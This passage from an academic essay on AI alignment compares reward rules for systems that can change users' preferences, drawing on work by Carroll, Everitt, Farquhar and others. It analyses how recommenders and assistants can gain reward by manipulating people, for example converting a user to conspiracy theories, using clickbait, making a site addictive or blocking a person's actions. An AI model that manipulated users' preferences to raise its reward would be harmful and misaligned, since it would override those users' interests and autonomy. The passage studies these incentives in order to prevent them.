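| Privileged reward | One standard that the developer picks | Ideal or informed preferences | Depends on the standard |
| ParetoUD | Every person she could become | Bykvist's Dominance | No |

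Ines's and Maya's original preferences both favour leaving them alone, and their later preferences both favour the change. Every rule in the table therefore treats them the same way, unless a developer using a privileged reward has already decided that Maya's later tastes are a good standard and Ines's are not.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two examples that have identical rewards. In one, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, into exercising. Doing nothing scores +10 by the person's original standard, while influencing them scores −100 by that standard and +100 by the new one. Over three steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 in real-time reward, against +30 for doing nothing. A rule based only on these numbers can't permit influencing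 Diana while forbidding influencing Bob.

They consider the reply that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes the two cases. They accept that a developer could add it in principle, but doubt that anyone could learn and represent everything relevant in practice.

Maya's case shows some of what the model leaves out. Her objection to hearing jazz may apply only while she dislikes it, just as someone may want an ice cream only if she still feels like one. Her reward function scores what the service plays, but gives no extra credit for hearing jazz after she has come to love it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions could also evaluate changes from one reward function to another. If Maya already wished to broaden her taste, and fulfilling that wish was worth more than 20 points to her, scoring by her initial preferences would favour jazz. Ines has no such wish about bus tickets.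 A reactive theorist uses the same kind of prior wish to explain why a new hobby can be good for someone. Scoring by initial preferences also avoids Zinke's problem of a pill that erases the wish first, because those preferences still count after the wish is gone.

### Initial preferences or current ones

In the examples of Ines and Maya, relying on initial preferences seems safe but restrictive. The other examples show that it isn't reliably safe. The table compares what three of the rules recommend.

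| Example | Real-time reward | Initial reward | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | Convert him | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Derek's ambition to be a poet | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave him alone |
| A news site that can use clickbait | Show news until the last step | Always show clickbait | Show news |
| Diana on the couch | Nudge her | Leave her there | Leave her there |

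In the clickbait example, real-time reward does better than a score based on a reader's initial trust, because only real-time reward reflects her later disappointment with the site. The exception is the final step, when disappointing her can no longer reduce the system's future reward.

Scoring by a person's initial preferences can also reward a system for keeping those preferences fixed. Carroll and colleagues consider a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. At first the person enjoys only serving the soup, but doing any task makes her enjoy it more. If she puts an onion in a pot, she will start to enjoy that too, and may spend less time on serving. A robot that scores by her initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block her way to the pot. A robot that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to change her preferences, because each soup requires three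 onions but only one serving. It can increase the reward by blocking her way to the plates until she starts putting onions in the pot.

Learning a new reward function from time to time doesn't necessarily fix the lock-in. If the developer doesn't ask Bob what he wants until he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and he will give the same answer when asked again.

Maximising real-time reward can also lead a system to influence a person even when her original reward function and the one that influence would give her both favour doing nothing. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing is worth 5 by the original function and 25 by the new one, while influencing her is worth 0 and 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 in real-time reward, while influencing her at every step except the last earns 185, because the new function gives both actions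 higher scores.

Bykvist's philosopher had the same pattern of attitudes. She would prefer Oxford wherever she lived, but would like her life more in Sweden. Bykvist concluded that Sweden was better for her. Carroll and colleagues instead respect the preference that both reward functions share, citing the person's autonomy. They also doubt that numbers from different states of mind can be compared on one scale, which is the same doubt raised about premise 3 of the pill argument. A developer who uses real-time reward has to assume that such numbers are comparable.

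Final reward gives the system even more freedom to change people, because it counts only the last evaluation. Ordinary training on human ratings resembles this rule if we treat each token of a reply as a step, since the person rates the reply after reading all of it. If we treat the whole reply as one step, the same training looks myopic. In the table of eight rules, myopic reward blocks Ines's pill only because it evaluates the step using the preferences she had beforehand. If the company asks for her rating afterwards, myopic reward will favour the pill.

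A company may also wrongly think that its system is myopic. Suppose Maya's service chooses each song by predicting how long she will keep listening that evening. It plans only one song at a time, but its prediction depends on what the current version would play next. The company repeatedly collects data from the current version, trains a better predictor and puts an improved version into use. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process ends with the same behaviour as a system trained to maximise listening over the whole evening. They note that YouTube was choosing videos in a similar way in 2016, to maximise watch time per session.

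They also report a test in which YouTube reduced clickbait by training its recommender over a longer horizon. This doesn't show that longer horizons are safer in general, because a system that plans further ahead may stop using clickbait and learn to make the site addictive instead.

### Baselines, penalties and delicate states

Another approach scores the system's effects by the preferences the user would have had without it. Unlike a score based on initial preferences, this one counts the young man's later wish for a pension, because he will come to want one whatever his assistant does.

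Everitt and colleagues describe a version of this approach in which the agent works out which reward function it would have ended up with under a fixed "safe" policy. In the grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have corrected the program, so it collects diamonds. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

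With people, the approach has the same problems as Dietz's rule. Under it, the service should count Maya's future love of jazz if a friend is about to introduce her to it, but not if the service would introduce her itself, so the value of the same evening of jazz depends on who introduced her to it. Heathwood's case of Steven is also a problem. While Steven is depressed he doesn't care about the weather, and without treatment he never will. An assistant that used those preferences would have no reason to choose the drug that makes him like the cold over the one that makes him like warmth, although he will live in Fargo for the rest of his life.

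The baseline can be hard to define because a recommender has to show people something. Carroll and Dragan's 2022 simulation used random recommendations as the baseline. For their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use the posts that a site ranking by upvotes would show, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

A developer could also let the system change users' preferences but penalise it for doing so, as the 2022 paper proposed. In a simple version, the developer subtracts half a point from the real-time score for every point of preference strength that the system adds or removes. Ines's pill removes preferences with a total strength of 10 and adds preferences with a total strength of 20, so the penalty is 15. The pill raises her score by only 14 before the penalty, so the system should not give it to her. A small enough change, such as a new liking for one kind of music,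 could still raise the score by more than the penalty.

This penalty resembles the threshold that St. Jules rejected, and a large enough gain outweighs it too. A pill that gave Ines two preferences of strength 20 would raise her score by 34 and incur a penalty of 25, so a system trained to maximise the score minus the penalty should give it to her. A higher penalty rate would prevent this, but it would also prevent more of the changes people welcome. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad for someone. Recovery from depression can change nearly everything a person wants, while a pill that only made Ines stop loving her sister would change a single preference.

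Farquhar, Carey and Everitt take a more selective approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to influence it with bad results, as might be true of a person's political beliefs. They try to remove the system's incentive to control the delicate part, rather than find a better way to score changes to it. They use a causal diagram to trace how the system's actions affect its reward, and the objective gives no credit for effects that pass through the delicate part.

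For example, if Nora's wants are delicate, the chatbot is rewarded for how well a trip suits the wants she would have had anyway. The cruise then earns 0.3, however much she comes to love the idea, and the cottage earns 0.7. The chatbot might still change her wants by accident, but it would earn no extra reward for doing so. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning roughly that a system that isn't trying to influence it won't seriously damage it.

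Carroll and colleagues point out that many real settings don't appear stable, including a simulated recommender in Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's own paper. They therefore define influence more broadly, to include side effects. By their definition, an objective gives an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it changes how the person's preferences develop. An objective that rewarded a system only for acting at random could meet this definition, if random behaviour happened to change people.

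### Systems that are uncertain what the person wants

In the approaches so far, the developer specifies a standard for the system to apply. In an assistance game, a framework developed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others, the system's goal is to satisfy the person's real preferences, which it isn't given and must infer from what she says and does. Everitt and colleagues show that, under conditions like those for the grid agent, such a system has only one reason to influence what she says and does, which is to make it more informative about her preferences. In the grid, the system goes straight to the user to find out what to collect.

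Even with this motive, a system might forcefully interrogate someone to learn more about her preferences. The more basic difficulty is that the system never observes preferences directly, so it can't learn from experience how they affect behaviour. The designer has to specify that relationship. Designers commonly assume that people choose roughly rationally and are more likely to pick better options, but this doesn't describe someone whose behaviour the system has corrupted.

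Suppose a system assigns a 10 per cent probability to Ines wanting to collect bus tickets, and assumes that she is nine times as likely to praise them if she does. If she praises them once, the probability rises to 50 per cent, and a second, independent instance of praise raises it to 90 per cent. But if she has taken the pill, she will praise them whatever she wanted before. A system that accounts for this gets no information about her original preferences from the praise, so its estimate stays at 10 per cent, while one that doesn't will count her praise as evidence that she wanted to collect them all along.

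The model treats the person's preferences as fixed, so it leaves open which of Ines's two sets of preferences the system should try to discover. If the designer chooses the original set, the system should disregard both Ines's enthusiasm after the pill and Maya's new love of jazz. If the designer assumes instead that Maya has always wanted music she would love, the system has a reason to play her jazz, but assuming that Ines has always wanted activities she would love would equally be a reason to give her the pill.

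We could try to avoid this result by asking what a better-informed Ines would want. Carroll and colleagues classify such ideals as privileged rewards, because the developer has to decide whose judgement counts as better. Rosati's problem returns, since information alone didn't settle whether the ideal Ines from before the pill or the one from after it should judge. Being uncertain about preferences helps a system that doesn't know what someone wants, but it can't settle which preferences count when a change alters them.

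### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues designed one of their rules, ParetoUD, to avoid choosing among a person's possible selves. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From these policies, ParetoUD selects one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. The reward functions don't need a common scale, because the rule compares scores only within each one.

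The rule allows some changes. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. While undecided, Taylor would be glad of either career. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, Taylor would prefer teaching. In all three cases, Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst, so a system may persuade Taylor to take up either career. The rule can also allow encouraging Zinke's tone-deaf teenager to paint, as long as she doesn't lose anything she now wants by painting.

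It rules out Ines's pill, because her original preferences favour her ordinary life. But it also rules out Maya's jazz, because each evening of jazz lowers her score by two points when judged by her present tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the only policy that passes is to do nothing. They suggest that developers might then reconsider whether to build the system.

Bykvist's Dominance can rank three lives in a cycle because it uses different preferences for each pair. ParetoUD avoids this by using the same set for every comparison, but that set includes preferences the person doesn't have and may never have. Suppose Ines's adviser could help her buy the house by the sea, but could also persuade her to dread the sea. The possible Ines who dreads the sea would reject the house, so ParetoUD forbids the adviser from helping her buy it, even if the adviser would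 never persuade her to dread the sea. A more persuasive adviser could give Ines a wider range of preferences, any of which could rule out its help.

The rule also requires the developer to know what those selves would want. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from other people, assuming that anyone in the same state of mind has the same reward function. Maya's service could ask listeners who already love jazz. This may work well for music, but it amounts to asking the vampires in L. A. Paul's example whether it is good to be a vampire. Their answers show what people want after the change, but not whether the change would be good for someone who has not undergone it.

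### Standards other than preferences

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must choose between systems so cautious that they often do nothing and systems that rely on a judgement about which influences are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a settled theory of changing preferences. They also recognise that a reward function may not be the best way to express norms.

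*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues, argues that developers should align AI systems with standards suited to the systems' social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A music teacher may try to make a pupil love jazz, because pupils go to teachers partly to develop their taste. A travel agent has no similar permission to make Nora long for a cruise just because the company has places to sell. These standards can therefore distinguish cases that look the same when we compare only the preferences before and after a change.

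They also limit how far the system defers to the user. Suppose Nora, now devoted to cruises, says she is glad the chatbot persuaded her. Under the travel agent's standard, the persuasion is still wrong, just as the loss of Ines's sister still counts on Voorhoeve's list when Ines no longer minds. Anyone who adopted a preference theory to avoid overruling people about their own good will find this uncomfortable. Negotiation doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because the systems that the negotiators are trying to regulate may have changed their preferences too.
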